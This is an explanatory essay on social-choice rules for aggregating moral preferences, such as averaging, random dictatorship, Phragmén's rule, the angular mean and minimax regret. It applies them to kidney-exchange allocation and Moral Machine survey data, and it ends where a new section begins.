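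Real groups are not uniform. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups to keep the analysis simple, and that the problems remain when views vary within groups. Several minorities can make the problems worse. Suppose 60% of people care only about the number of lives, 20% only about protecting passengers and 20% only about protecting pedestrians. The two smaller groups cancel each other out when everyone's views are averaged, and both lose every dispute with the majority.

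A proportional share of disputes is also only one standard for judging a rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that deciding by the averaged weights maximises total welfare if a person's weighted score for an option measures that person's welfare. They also cite the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences meet standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

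These conditions are hard to meet in a survey about strangers. A fitted score reflects how strongly and consistently a respondent favours an outcome, not how much she would benefit from it. Respondents' scores also have no common unit for comparison. Someone who accepts the theorem still has to decide how much each person's utility should count.

### What the Moral Machine data show

Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted preference vectors to individuals in the Moral Machine data and in a kidney survey that asked each person many more questions:

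| | Kidney survey | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per person | 480 | 69 |
| New answers predicted correctly | 87.8% | 60.1% |
| Average majority margin | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Welfare lost by following one randomly drawn person | 15.7% | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option. A margin of 0.41 means an average split of about 70 to 30, and 0.66 means about 83 to 17. People in the kidney survey mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a patient and differed over how much, while people in the Moral Machine data often disagreed about the direction as well. Averaging gives minorities least at wide angles, which are therefore a more serious concern for cars than for kidneys.

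The last row compares averaging with a random dictatorship. By this measure, giving up averaging lowers welfare much more for the Moral Machine, where disagreement is greater. Anyone who wants to give minorities more influence over crash decisions therefore has to accept a larger loss in total welfare or reject this way of measuring it.

Both Moral Machine figures depend on individual models that were barely better than guessing and badly overconfident. Their log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, while giving every answer a 50% chance would have scored 0.693. Some of the apparent disagreement about direction is therefore probably noise. Noothigattu and colleagues had about a fifth as many answers per person.

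Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated how much each person's participation helps or harms every other person. To check these estimates, they randomly split each person's answers in half and calculated the estimates separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for the kidney survey but only 0.08 for the Moral Machine. The Moral Machine has too few answers from each voter to determine reliably who gains and who loses when a particular person's judgements enter the average. An average over a million voters may still be fairly accurate, because many individual errors cancel out.

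## Giving minority views a share of the decisions

Averaging people's weights usually gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed decisions, and sometimes none. The alternative is to keep people's views separate and decide some of the cases by each one.

### Drawing new weights for each pair

Freedman tried this in 2020 with the survey in which 289 people had compared eight kinds of patient. Instead of fitting one score to each kind of patient, she used a model that economists developed to estimate how consumers' tastes differ. It describes the value a respondent places on giving a patient a kidney as

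U = β₁ × (aged 30) + β₂ × (drinks rarely) + β₃ × (no other major health problems) + ε.

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ differ from person to person, and ε is a random error that allows for inconsistent answers. The model assumes the weights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, across the population. Fitting the model means finding the average weights, and the pattern of variation around them, that make the 289 sets of answers most probable. Because each person gave 28 answers, the model can distinguish someone who consistently puts drinking first from someone who wavers.

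The exchange then works like this:

1. When a patient and donor join, the computer draws a set of weights at random from the fitted distribution.
2. It uses them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Each day it uses the scores to break ties between the largest possible matchings, picking the one with the highest total.

The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own views.

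As a side effect of the third step, a disagreement about a patient who will be treated either way can decide which other patient gets a kidney. In the three-pair exchange, donor 2's kidney can go to patient 1 or patient 3. Suppose pair 2's weights favour patient 1, with a score of 0.8 against 0.6 for patient 3. Patient 2 gets a kidney in either swap, from donor 1 in one and donor 3 in the other, and those two pairs have drawn different weights. If pair 1's weights give patient 2 a score of 0.5 and pair 3's give 0.9, the swap that treats patient 1 totals 1.3 and the swap that treats patient 3 totals 1.5, so patient 3 gets the kidney. Using one draw for all the pairs in a day's matching would largely avoid this.

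Freedman compared three algorithms, running each 50 times on five years of simulated daily matching. All three matched about 62% of patients. Their average ranks, where 1 is best and 8 is worst, differed:

| How the computer chooses between equally large matchings | Median average rank |
|---|---|
| All patients count equally | 4.06 |
| One fixed score for each kind of patient | 3.66 |
| New weights for each pair | 3.24 |

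Drawing new weights improved the average rank further, by about as much as the fixed scores had. The comparison favours this method, though, because Freedman ranked each transplant by the same drawn weights that the algorithm used to choose it.

With fixed scores, the exchange matched nearly every patient of the most popular kind. With new weights for each pair, popular patients still did better than others, but by a smaller margin.

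A normal distribution may describe some populations badly. Suppose 70% of people give age a weight of 3 and drinking a weight of 1, and the other 30% do the reverse. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would give drinking more weight than age in about 33% of draws, which is close to the minority's real share. But in 38% of draws the two weights would be less than 1 apart, while everyone in this population has them 2 apart. Freedman also includes the random error when scoring patients, so some of the variation in who gets a kidney comes from respondents' inconsistency rather than their disagreement.

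### Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship, which picks one respondent at random to settle each disputed decision, needs no fitted distribution. If 30% of respondents would choose the older patient, their choice prevails in 30% of these disputes on average.

Nobody can gain by lying, because a respondent's answer matters only if the draw picks her, and then the rule does what she asked. Feffer and colleagues mention that Allan Gibbard, who analysed such rules, nevertheless called them "unattractive". They also cite a merit that Richard Zeckhauser pointed out. If ten voters in a hundred switch from one option to another, the first option's chance falls by ten percentage points, the second's rises by ten, and no other option is affected. Under majority rule, the same switch might have no effect or might change which option wins.

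A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes only on average. Over ten disputes, it has a 27% chance of winning exactly three, a 3% chance of winning none and a 5% chance of winning six or more. Over 1,000 disputes, it would nearly always win between 270 and 330. The agency has to make a new draw for each dispute. If it drew one respondent to set a permanent rule, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none.

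The draw can also pick someone whose view almost nobody shares. When one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature, 3% to 11% of the kidney survey's respondents still chose the other. Some of those answers were probably mistakes, but a random dictatorship would still follow them. An agency could exclude such choices before the draw. It would then have to decide which other choices to exclude, such as those of the 25 people who preferred a healthy 70-year-old heavy drinker to a 30-year-old light drinker whose cancer was in remission.

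With more than two options, a random dictatorship can miss a compromise. Suppose half the respondents rank three policies A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. The draw never chooses C, even if everyone thinks C is nearly as good as their favourite.

A random dictatorship follows the answers of one respondent drawn at random, so its result is only as reliable as that person's judgement. If survey answers are evidence of what is right, this method ignores most of the evidence. The case for it therefore has to treat the answers as votes.

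### Whether a lottery is fair

Many people would be appalled if a hospital told a man that he had missed out on a kidney because the computer happened to draw a respondent who disapproved of drinkers. A decision about who lives seems to call for a reason, and the draw doesn't provide one. The draw also treats like cases differently, since two identical disputes a week apart can have opposite results.

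Defenders of lotteries reply that chance is sometimes the fairest way to allocate something that people cannot share. If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, a coin toss gives each the same chance, while any other method would favour one of them without a good reason. The toss also treats like cases alike in one important way, because patients in identical disputes have identical chances.

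This is a good argument for a lottery between patients, but a random dictatorship is a lottery between respondents. A coin toss between a healthy 70-year-old who drinks rarely and a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily gives each a 50% chance. A random dictatorship based on the kidney survey gives the older patient 38% and the younger one 62%, because those were their shares of the vote. If their claims are equal, that is unfair to the older patient. If one claim is stronger, perhaps that patient should get the kidney, or the chances should match the strength of the claims, which vote shares do not measure.

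The defence must therefore rest on fairness to respondents. If each has an equal right to decide and only one can, drawing lots is fair to them for the same reason a coin toss is fair to two patients with equal claims. The patients may still object to bearing the consequences. Their objection is weakest in a kidney exchange of the kind Freedman studied, because without moral weights the software would choose arbitrarily between equally large matchings. It is much stronger on a waiting list, where the draw would replace a published formula that can be used to explain each patient's place.

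Repeated draws do help patients whom a fixed rule would always pass over. Under fixed scores, the 70-year-old would lose to a 30-year-old heavy drinker in all five of five disputes. With a 38% chance of winning each draw, he would have about a 91% chance of winning at least once.

### Keeping count of who has won

A rule can also give minorities a share without using chance, by keeping track of whose choices have won so far. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study groups that make a series of decisions, with each voter naming the options she approves of. If 30% of voters agree every time, they should approve of at least 30% of the results. If the same 30% agree in only 10 of 20 decisions, they should approve of at least three results. Nobody has to identify the groups in advance, which is useful because members of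 an opinion minority may not know they belong to one.

One of the rules adapts a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which supporters of the winning option share. The rule picks the option that would leave its supporters with the lowest load. Frequent winners build up more load than frequent losers, so the losers eventually win a decision.

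Suppose seven people always want the younger patient to come first and three always want the older one. If the majority wins the first decision, each of its members takes on a load of 1/7, or about 0.14. If the minority wins, each of its members takes on 1/3, or about 0.33. The majority wins because its load per member is lower.

| Decision | Load on each majority member if the majority wins | Load on each minority member if the minority wins | Winner |
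|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | Majority |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Majority |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Minority |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | Majority |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | Majority |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Minority |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Majority |
| 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Majority |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie; say the majority |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.00 | Minority |

The majority wins seven decisions and the minority three. A separate vote on each decision would have given the majority all ten.

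The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter the same budget and charges the supporters of each winning option. In this example, every decision costs 1 and everyone starts with 1. The majority can pay less per head, so it wins the first seven decisions and runs out of money. The totals are the same, but the minority has to wait for the last three decisions to win any. The agency would also need to know the number of decisions in advance to set the price, and a kidney exchange doesn't know how many disputes it will face.

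The minority can lose its whole share while it waits. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, 70 voters are on one side and 30 on the other. The minority members agree with each other for the first seven rounds, but each wants something different in the last three. The majority wins the first seven rounds as before. By then no minority member has a large enough budget to secure an option alone, and the usual ways of settling the leftover rounds also give those rounds to the majority. Phragmén's rule would have guaranteed this minority at least two decisions.

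A third rule, Proportional Approval Voting, chooses the results of all the decisions together. A voter's first win counts for 1, her second for 1/2, her third for 1/3 and so on, and the rule picks the set of results with the highest total across all voters. In the ten-person example, an eighth win for the seven-person majority would add 7/8, while a third win for the three-person minority adds 1, so the split is again seven to three. This rule gives the strongest guarantees of the three, but it needs everyone's votes on every decision before making the first. It therefore couldn't allocate kidneys as they arrive, though it could help a committee settle many parts of a policy at once.

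Like a lottery, Phragmén's rule can decide identical disputes differently. The younger patient in decision 3 loses only because younger patients won decisions 1 and 2. He might find that harder to accept than losing a draw, because by then he had no chance of winning. The order of the cases can change who wins, so whoever controls the order can influence the results. In this basic form, the rule also gives every dispute the same weight, whether the patients differ by one drink a week or by 40 years of age.

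### How voters can exploit the count

People can also gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the ten people in the example first face a decision on which they all agree. If everyone votes honestly, each takes on a load of 0.10. In the disputes about age that follow, the majority wins the first two and the minority wins the third. But if the three minority members pretend to oppose the unanimous choice, that choice still wins and the other seven carry its whole load. The minority then wins the second dispute instead of the third.

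Chandak and colleagues report that no proportional rule of this kind can prevent such tricks. This follows from an impossibility theorem that Peters proved in 2018 for committee elections. A random dictatorship avoids the problem because it gives a proportional share only on average, while these rules guarantee one. Lying would be hard in a system where models fitted to an old survey cast the votes, since respondents would have to foresee the disputes when they filled in the survey. It would be much easier for members of a committee that votes on each case.

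### A test with 197 countries

Chandak and colleagues tried their rules on the Moral Machine data. Individuals had answered too few questions to be modelled reliably, so the researchers fitted one model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 samples and gave each country one vote. They held 100 rounds, each with 100 possible outcomes. They chose outcomes that divided the countries, because the models gave very similar answers on randomly chosen outcomes. Each country approved only its favourite outcome.

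They also trained a single model on pooled answers, with 100 samples from each country. In 84% of rounds, it made the same choice as plain approval voting, in which the most popular option wins. Pooling people's answers therefore seems to favour the majority, much as a vote on each case does, rather than blend the countries' views in proportion.

The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than approval voting. When the researchers ranked the countries by how often they got their way, the country a quarter of the way up from the bottom did better under the proportional rules. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well, was also much lower.

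This shows more equal treatment of countries, but not necessarily of people. Each country's model mainly reflects the prevailing view among that country's respondents, so someone whose view is unpopular everywhere gains little. Chandak and colleagues caution that their results do not show such models are ready for use.

Proportional rules need not lower average satisfaction much. When Chandak and colleagues applied them to ballots from Shasta County in California and 14 counties in Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting produced a more equal result than the counties' actual method, with almost the same average satisfaction.

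### Finding one fixed set of weights

A fixed set of weights decides identical cases the same way, and an agency can publish it in advance. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked whether any such set could also be proportional over many decisions. They found one that is by averaging the directions of people's preference vectors instead of the weights themselves.

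Their angular mean is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's vectors. Suppose a minority makes up a fraction α of the population and its vector is at an angle θ from the majority's, in a plane. The angular mean is then at the angle φ from the majority's vector that minimises

(1 − α)φ² + α(θ − φ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives φ = αθ. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputes, the same formula as under ordinary averaging, so its share is exactly α. The table compares the two methods for a 30% minority.

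| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average: angle from the majority | Minority's share of disputes | Angular mean: angle from the majority | Minority's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.9° | 29.6% | 9° | 30% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 25.8% | 27° | 30% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 12.5% | 45° | 30% |

This is an impressive result for a rule that uses neither chance nor a record of earlier decisions. Baharav and colleagues also tried distributions in which some directions were more likely than others, and the angular mean stayed proportional by their measure. But the result depends on there being many kinds of dispute, because no fixed rule could divide the decisions in a single recurring dispute between the two sides. In the earlier example, where the only dispute is between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, the angular mean puts weights of 0.89 on being young and 0.45 on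 drinking rarely, so the minority still loses every time.

The compromise can also be strange. Suppose 70% of people want younger patients to come first, 30% want older patients to come first, and nobody thinks drinking matters. The two groups' vectors point in opposite directions, and their angular mean is 54 degrees from the majority's vector. A formula with only these two features would therefore give a weight of 0.59 to being young and 0.81 to drinking. The minority gets its 30% because a feature that neither group considers relevant sometimes outweighs age. The formula could favour either light or heavy drinkers, since both versions are equally close to people's views. Either choice would disadvantage some patients for a reason that nobody accepts, and a lottery would be fairer to them.

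With more than two groups, the guarantee is weaker. Baharav and colleagues prove that each group agrees with the rule in at least its proportional share of all comparisons, including those on which everyone agrees. In the earlier example, 60% of people care only about the number of lives, while one group of 20% favours passengers and another favours pedestrians. The two small groups cancel each other out here too, so the angular mean equals the majority's vector. Each small group agrees with the majority in half of all comparisons, which meets the 20% guarantee even though the rule follows the majority whenever they disagree.

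Under the angular mean, a minority can gain a lot by exaggerating its views. If the minority at 90 degrees reports a vector at 170 degrees while the majority reports honestly, the mean moves from 27 to 51 degrees. The minority, which is 30% of the population, then wins 57% of the disputes.

### How much the kind of average matters in practice

Baharav and colleagues compared the ordinary and angular means of preference vectors from 404 people in a kidney survey and from 137 countries in the Moral Machine data. The typical angle was 57 degrees between two people in the kidney survey and 21 degrees between two countries. The two means were about 1 degree apart for the kidney survey and 0.03 degrees apart for the Moral Machine, so choosing between them made practically no difference. Pooling each country's answers hides the disagreement within it, so the small angle between countries doesn't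 show that individuals agree.

They then kept only the two features that divided people most. They also tested Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that ranks patients in batches of ten. It repeatedly picks the patient with the most Borda points and then reduces the influence of the voters who contributed most to that choice. Baharav and colleagues report each voter's agreement with the rule as a multiple of an equal share, which is 1/404 of all comparisons for a person in the kidney survey. Converting their figures to percentages shows how often each rule agreed with the voter it served worst:

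| Data | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney survey, all eight features | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Kidney survey, two most divisive features | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Moral Machine, all 24 features | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Moral Machine, two most divisive features | 0.3% | 1.4% | 22% |

With the divisive features, the angular mean did several times better than the ordinary average and met its guarantee. But a guarantee of 1/404 does very little for one person, and the worst-served person still disagreed with the rule more than 99% of the time. The Borda-based rule did far better because it can adjust its ranking within each batch. The drawback is that the order of two patients may depend on who else is in the batch.

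### Protecting the group that does worst

An agency could use minimax regret instead of giving each group a share of the decisions. A group's regret is the gap between how much it values its favourite policy and how much it values the chosen one. Under minimax regret, the agency chooses the policy that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible.

Suppose a majority of 70% and a minority of 30% rate three policies out of ten:

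| Policy | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Majority's regret | Minority's regret | Average rating per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7.6 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5.8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 |

Policy A has the highest average, but minimax regret selects C because neither group loses more than 3 points under it. Group size doesn't affect the choice, so a minority of 1% would get the same protection as one of 30%. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a group.

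Feffer and colleagues note that earlier work by Caroline Johnston and co-authors used minimax group regret to decide how to allocate scarce COVID-19 supplies. Feffer and colleagues also warn that groups may be able to manipulate the rule. In the example, the minority could claim to value C at only 1. Its apparent regret under C would then rise to 9, and the rule would switch to B, the minority's favourite.

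A later study deals with the step before this, which is learning what each person prefers. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to compare policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. A method that chose the questions for each person did 21% better than random questions at finding policies the person valued highly. Better information about preferences would help any of these rules, but minimax regret also needs ratings that mean the same thing across groups, which comparisons between policies don't provide.

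### Letting groups block options

A minority may care more about preventing results it finds intolerable than about winning its share of disputes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proposes rules that let groups block options and leave the choice among the rest to another procedure. Each person rates the options and says which are acceptable.

Under the simplest rule, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it near the bottom. Larger groups can block options that their members rank higher. For a group with 30% of the people to block an option, every member must prefer more than 70% of the options to it. If the options are 100 possible formulas and the members rank them identically, the group can block up to 29 of them.

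This rule can approve options that hardly anyone accepts, because people who reject an option may disagree about what would be better. In each of 60 tests based on a kidney survey of 301 people, it approved at least one option that fewer than half of them accepted. In a typical test, only 8% supported the least popular approved option.

A second version measures a group's size against the number of people who accept the option, instead of against the whole population. If everyone outside the group accepts it, a group of s people out of n can block up to s/(n − s) of the options:

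| Size of the group | Share of options it can block under the simple rule | Share under the second version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 45% | 45% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Small groups keep roughly proportional power, and an option fails if more than half the population rejects it. Requiring only majority acceptance would not protect minorities in the same way. In 37 of the 60 kidney tests, at least one option passed under that requirement even though a group was large enough to block it under the simple rule.

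Neither version would help a 30% minority when the choice is between two patients. The minority could block one patient only if its members preferred more than 70% of the options to that patient under the simple rule, or more than 57% under the second version, and the other patient makes up only 50% of the options. Blocking is more useful when an agency is choosing among many formulas.

The choice of options also matters for the affected minority. In the kidney tests, the options were 100 imaginary patients, so blocking one meant declaring someone unacceptable as a recipient. A group that strongly disapproved of heavy drinkers could exclude them, even if most people would have given them a kidney. If groups could block formulas instead, they could stop one that treated drinkers too harshly, but they could also stop one that treated drinkers too well.

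## Comparing rules by average and by minority satisfaction

An agency choosing between these rules has to decide whether to try to satisfy people as much as possible on average or to make sure that no group does too badly. An invented example shows when these aims conflict.

Suppose 80% of people rank five allocation policies A, C, D, E, B, and the other 20% rank them B, C, D, E, A. Each group's favourite is the other group's last choice, and both groups put C second.

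| Rule | Majority's average rank | Minority's average rank | Everyone's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.28 |
| Always C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under the lottery, members of the minority get their last choice 80% of the time and their first choice 20% of the time, which averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The average for everyone is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 2.28.

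The compromise, C, beats the lottery both on average and for the minority, because the lottery always gives one group its last choice. The majority does better under the lottery, but only by 0.2 of a place. A still has the best average, so the agency must decide whether moving the minority from its fifth choice to its second is worth worsening the overall average by 0.2.

Simulations by Chandak and colleagues show a similar weakness in letting one person decide at a time. They included a rule under which voters take turns choosing, which resembles a random dictatorship except that the chooser isn't picked by chance. This rule had the lowest average satisfaction in every simulated population. It also left the bottom quarter of voters much less satisfied than the proportional rules did, because proportional rules favour options that many people support.

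With only two options, no compromise exists. If 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, always following the majority gives an average rank of 1.2 and a minority rank of 2.0. The 80/20 lottery gives 1.32 and 1.8. Raising B's chance by ten percentage points improves each minority member's expected rank by 0.1 and worsens each majority member's by the same amount. Because the majority is four times as large, every gain for the minority makes the average worse.

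A tie between two patients leaves only two options, but a committee choosing a formula has many, so that is the time to look for a compromise, though one may not exist. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* found at least one option that every voter accepted in each of its 60 tests on Moral Machine data, but in none of its 60 kidney tests. This is partly because the voters in the kidney tests were 301 individuals, while those in the Moral Machine tests were 137 models, apparently one per country. The researchers also inferred what voters would accept instead of asking them.

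### What Freedman's average rank measures

Freedman compared three algorithms, and the one that drew new weights for each pair had the best average rank, at 3.24. But she judged each transplant by the weights drawn for it, so the average leaves out what everyone else would have thought of the match.

The five-policy example shows how much this matters. The lottery picks A if it draws someone from the majority and B if it draws someone from the minority, so the person drawn always gets their first choice. On Freedman's measure the lottery therefore scores a perfect 1.0, while always choosing A scores 1.8 because a fifth of the drawn views rank A last. Averaged across the whole population, the order reverses, with the lottery scoring 2.28 and A scoring 1.8.

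Freedman does not report a population-wide figure. Her results for the two algorithms she does not recommend should be close to such a figure, because the drawn weights used to evaluate the matches were not used to choose them. Only the method she recommends lacks even an approximate figure.

Judging from her other results, the average rank across the whole population under the new weights is probably between the 3.66 she found for fixed scores and the 4.06 for treating all patients equally. This average depends only on which kinds of patient get kidneys, and under the new weights each kind's chance of a match lay between its chances under the other two algorithms. An average in that range would make the new weights worse than fixed scores.

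Freedman prefers average rank to counting how often each kind of patient gets a kidney, because not everyone is better satisfied when popular patients do well. That is true, but matching more of the popular patients still improves the average across everyone. The case for drawing new weights therefore has to be that it gives minority views some influence. She could have tested this by reporting how people with different views, such as those who put drinking before age, ranked the matches.

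### What ranks leave out

Ranks depend on which options the agency lists, so the averages can change even if nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. If the agency removes D and E, which neither group wants most, A's average improves to 1.4 and the lottery's to 1.64, while C stays at 2.0, so the lottery now has a better average than C. If the agency instead adds two policies that both groups rank between C and their last choice, A's average worsens to 2.2 and C has the best average.

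Ranks also leave out strength of feeling. Suppose both groups rate their favourite 10 out of 10 and their last choice 0, and compare two possible ratings for C:

| Rule | Average rating | Minority's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 8.0 | 0 |
| 80/20 lottery | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Always C, if both groups rate it 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Always C, if both groups rate it 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rankings are the same in both cases, but C is the best policy in one case and a bad policy in the other. If both groups rate C at 1, even the minority prefers the lottery to C.

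Pairwise comparisons have the same limitation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population gives the same even split as one divided into two strongly opposed camps. Response times can give some indication of how strongly people feel, and researchers could also ask for ratings, but ratings are hard to compare between people. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) makes this point about life satisfaction surveys, where a move from 6 to 7 may mean more to one person than to another.

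A good average can mean only that people rarely disagree. Suppose the two groups face 100 two-option decisions and agree on 90 of them. Always following the majority gives the minority an average rank of 1.10, and the lottery gives it 1.08. These averages differ by only 0.02, although the minority loses all ten disputes under majority rule and wins an average of two under the lottery. An agency should therefore report results for disputed decisions separately.

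The choice of groups matters just as much. If the agency divides people by region, and every region splits 80 to 20, then always choosing A gives every region an average rank of 1.8. The regions look equal, although a fifth of the people in each always get their last choice. Dividing people by opinion would reveal this, but the agency has to know who gave which answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing.

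Even when a group is correctly identified, a rule can appear to give it a fair share of decisions while satisfying its members poorly. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four voters always have an option they both like, so four of eight decisions should go their way. A rule could instead choose two options that only the first of them likes and two that only the second likes. Four decisions would then please someone in the group, but each member would like only two. Chandak and colleagues therefore also use a stricter test, which requires at least one member to approve of the group's full share of decisions.

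### Averages, worst groups, quartiles and Gini coefficients

The next table compares four measures on the five-policy example and adds a rule that always chooses E, everyone's fourth choice. The lower quartile is the rank for the person a quarter of the way up from the worst served. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in points, where a first choice earns 4 and a last choice earns 0. The lottery's figures are averages over many draws.

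| Rule | Average rank | Worst-served group | Lower quartile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 80/20 lottery | 2.28 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Always C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Always E | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The rule that is worst for the minority has the best lower quartile. This is because the minority is only 20% of the population, so the person a quarter of the way up the satisfaction ranking belongs to the majority. If the minority were 30%, the rule's lower quartile would be 5.0.

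Chandak and colleagues used the quartile instead of the minimum because the least satisfied voter often approved of none of the decisions. The quartile worked well in their simulations with a minority of one third, where plain approval voting scored close to zero. They also simulated a minority of one fifth, whose low satisfaction the quartile can easily miss.

The Gini coefficient gives C and E the same perfect score, although everyone prefers C to E, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how satisfied people are.

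The rank of the worst-served group is the most direct measure of minority satisfaction, but it ignores what everyone else loses. By this measure E is better than the lottery because it improves the minority's rank from 4.2 to 4.0, even though it worsens the majority's rank from 1.8 to 4.0. The average, however, can look good when a small group always loses. It is probably best to report the average with the rank and size of each opinion group, and to argue openly about how to trade one against another.

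### The utilitarian case for the best average

A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, and the attraction of this approach is that it counts each person equally. If people benefit from having their views followed, and ranks measure that benefit, a utilitarian should choose A and follow the majority whenever there are two options.

The main objection to judging rules by average satisfaction is that many small satisfactions can outweigh a serious harm. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of an intolerant majority that dislikes even knowing that a small minority lives nearby. Adding up the satisfactions could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too fanciful to test a moral theory. Chang answers that however mild the prejudice, the sum favours the prejudiced if they outnumber their victims by enough. Similarly,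 a slight dislike of drinkers, shared by enough respondents, could outweigh one drinker's need for a kidney.

A modified version gives some people's satisfaction extra weight. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) treats the utilitarian rule and the Rawlsian rule, under which only the worst off count, as special cases of this approach. In the five-policy example, C scores higher than A once a minority member's rank counts more than about 1.33 times as much as a majority member's. The lottery scores higher than A only if that weight is above 4, and then always choosing B scores higher still. No fixed weighting makes the lottery better than both A and B, so the argument for it has to rest on something other than a fixed weighting.

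### The case for helping the worst served

John Rawls argued that people should choose the basic principles of their society without knowing who they would be. Someone behind this "veil of ignorance" would worry about ending up in the worst position. Applying this concern to allocation rules means giving priority to the people a rule satisfies least. This favours C, because everyone gets at least their second choice.

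Many people seem to share this concern. In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim studied people who chose on behalf of others while knowing how those others ranked the options. Most cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. This supports C over A, but another survey of moral judgements cannot prove that this priority is right.

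The objection to strict priority is that it ignores both the size of the group and how much everyone else loses. It would select E over the lottery despite the large loss to the majority. With only two options, it would require a fair coin toss whether the minority were 20% of the population or 1%.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* examines positions between the two extremes, motivated by triage. One of its conditions allows a decision-maker to care more about equality as people become better off, but not as they become worse off. For example, someone who prefers giving two people 10 and 4 to giving each of them 6 must also prefer giving them 5 and 2 to giving each of them 3. A committee that accepted this condition could not choose an unequal split over an equal one and then reverse that choice when a shortage left everyone proportionally worse off.

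### The case for proportional shares

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses this idea to argue for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If every respondent has an equally strong claim to decide, a group that makes up 20% of the respondents should get a 20% chance of deciding.

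Multiplying people's satisfactions instead of adding them leads to the same answer. This measure, called Nash welfare, favours options with broad support, because one person at zero brings the whole product to zero. Suppose there are two options, which each person rates 10 or 0, and a lottery picks B with probability q. The 80 majority members expect 10(1 − q) each and the 20 minority members expect 10q each. The product is

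[10(1 − q)]⁸⁰ × [10q]²⁰,

which is highest when q is 0.2. If the agency then finds a compromise that everyone rates 9, the same measure prefers the compromise to any lottery.

Proportional power can also help people reach a compromise. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) points out that under majority rule even a 49% faction may have no influence, so the majority has no reason to bargain with it. If a lottery decides when talks fail, the majority has something to lose. In the example with ratings, the majority expects 8 from the lottery and the minority expects 2, so both would gain from a policy they both rate 9. The majority would refuse a policy it rated 7, even though the average would rise from 6.8 to at least 7 if the minority also rated it 7 or higher.

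Critics object that sharing out decisions between moral views treats patients arbitrarily. Ronald Dworkin called laws that do this "checkerboard" statutes. An allocation rule that penalised drinkers only for kidneys that arrived on a Tuesday would be an example. Both sides would get some of what they wanted, but two identical patients could be treated differently for a reason that neither side accepts. Westmoreland rejects the claim that only Dworkin's theory of law can explain what is wrong with this. If he is right, people who reject that theory still have reason to object. Choosing C avoids the problem because it applies the same policy to every patient.

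C does ask people to live with a policy they think is second best. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and Abortion controversy*, distinguishes accepting a moral compromise from admitting an error. Someone who compromises still thinks her original position was better, so her reasons for compromising must come from the disagreement itself, such as a wish to treat the other side fairly.

### What each person could reasonably reject

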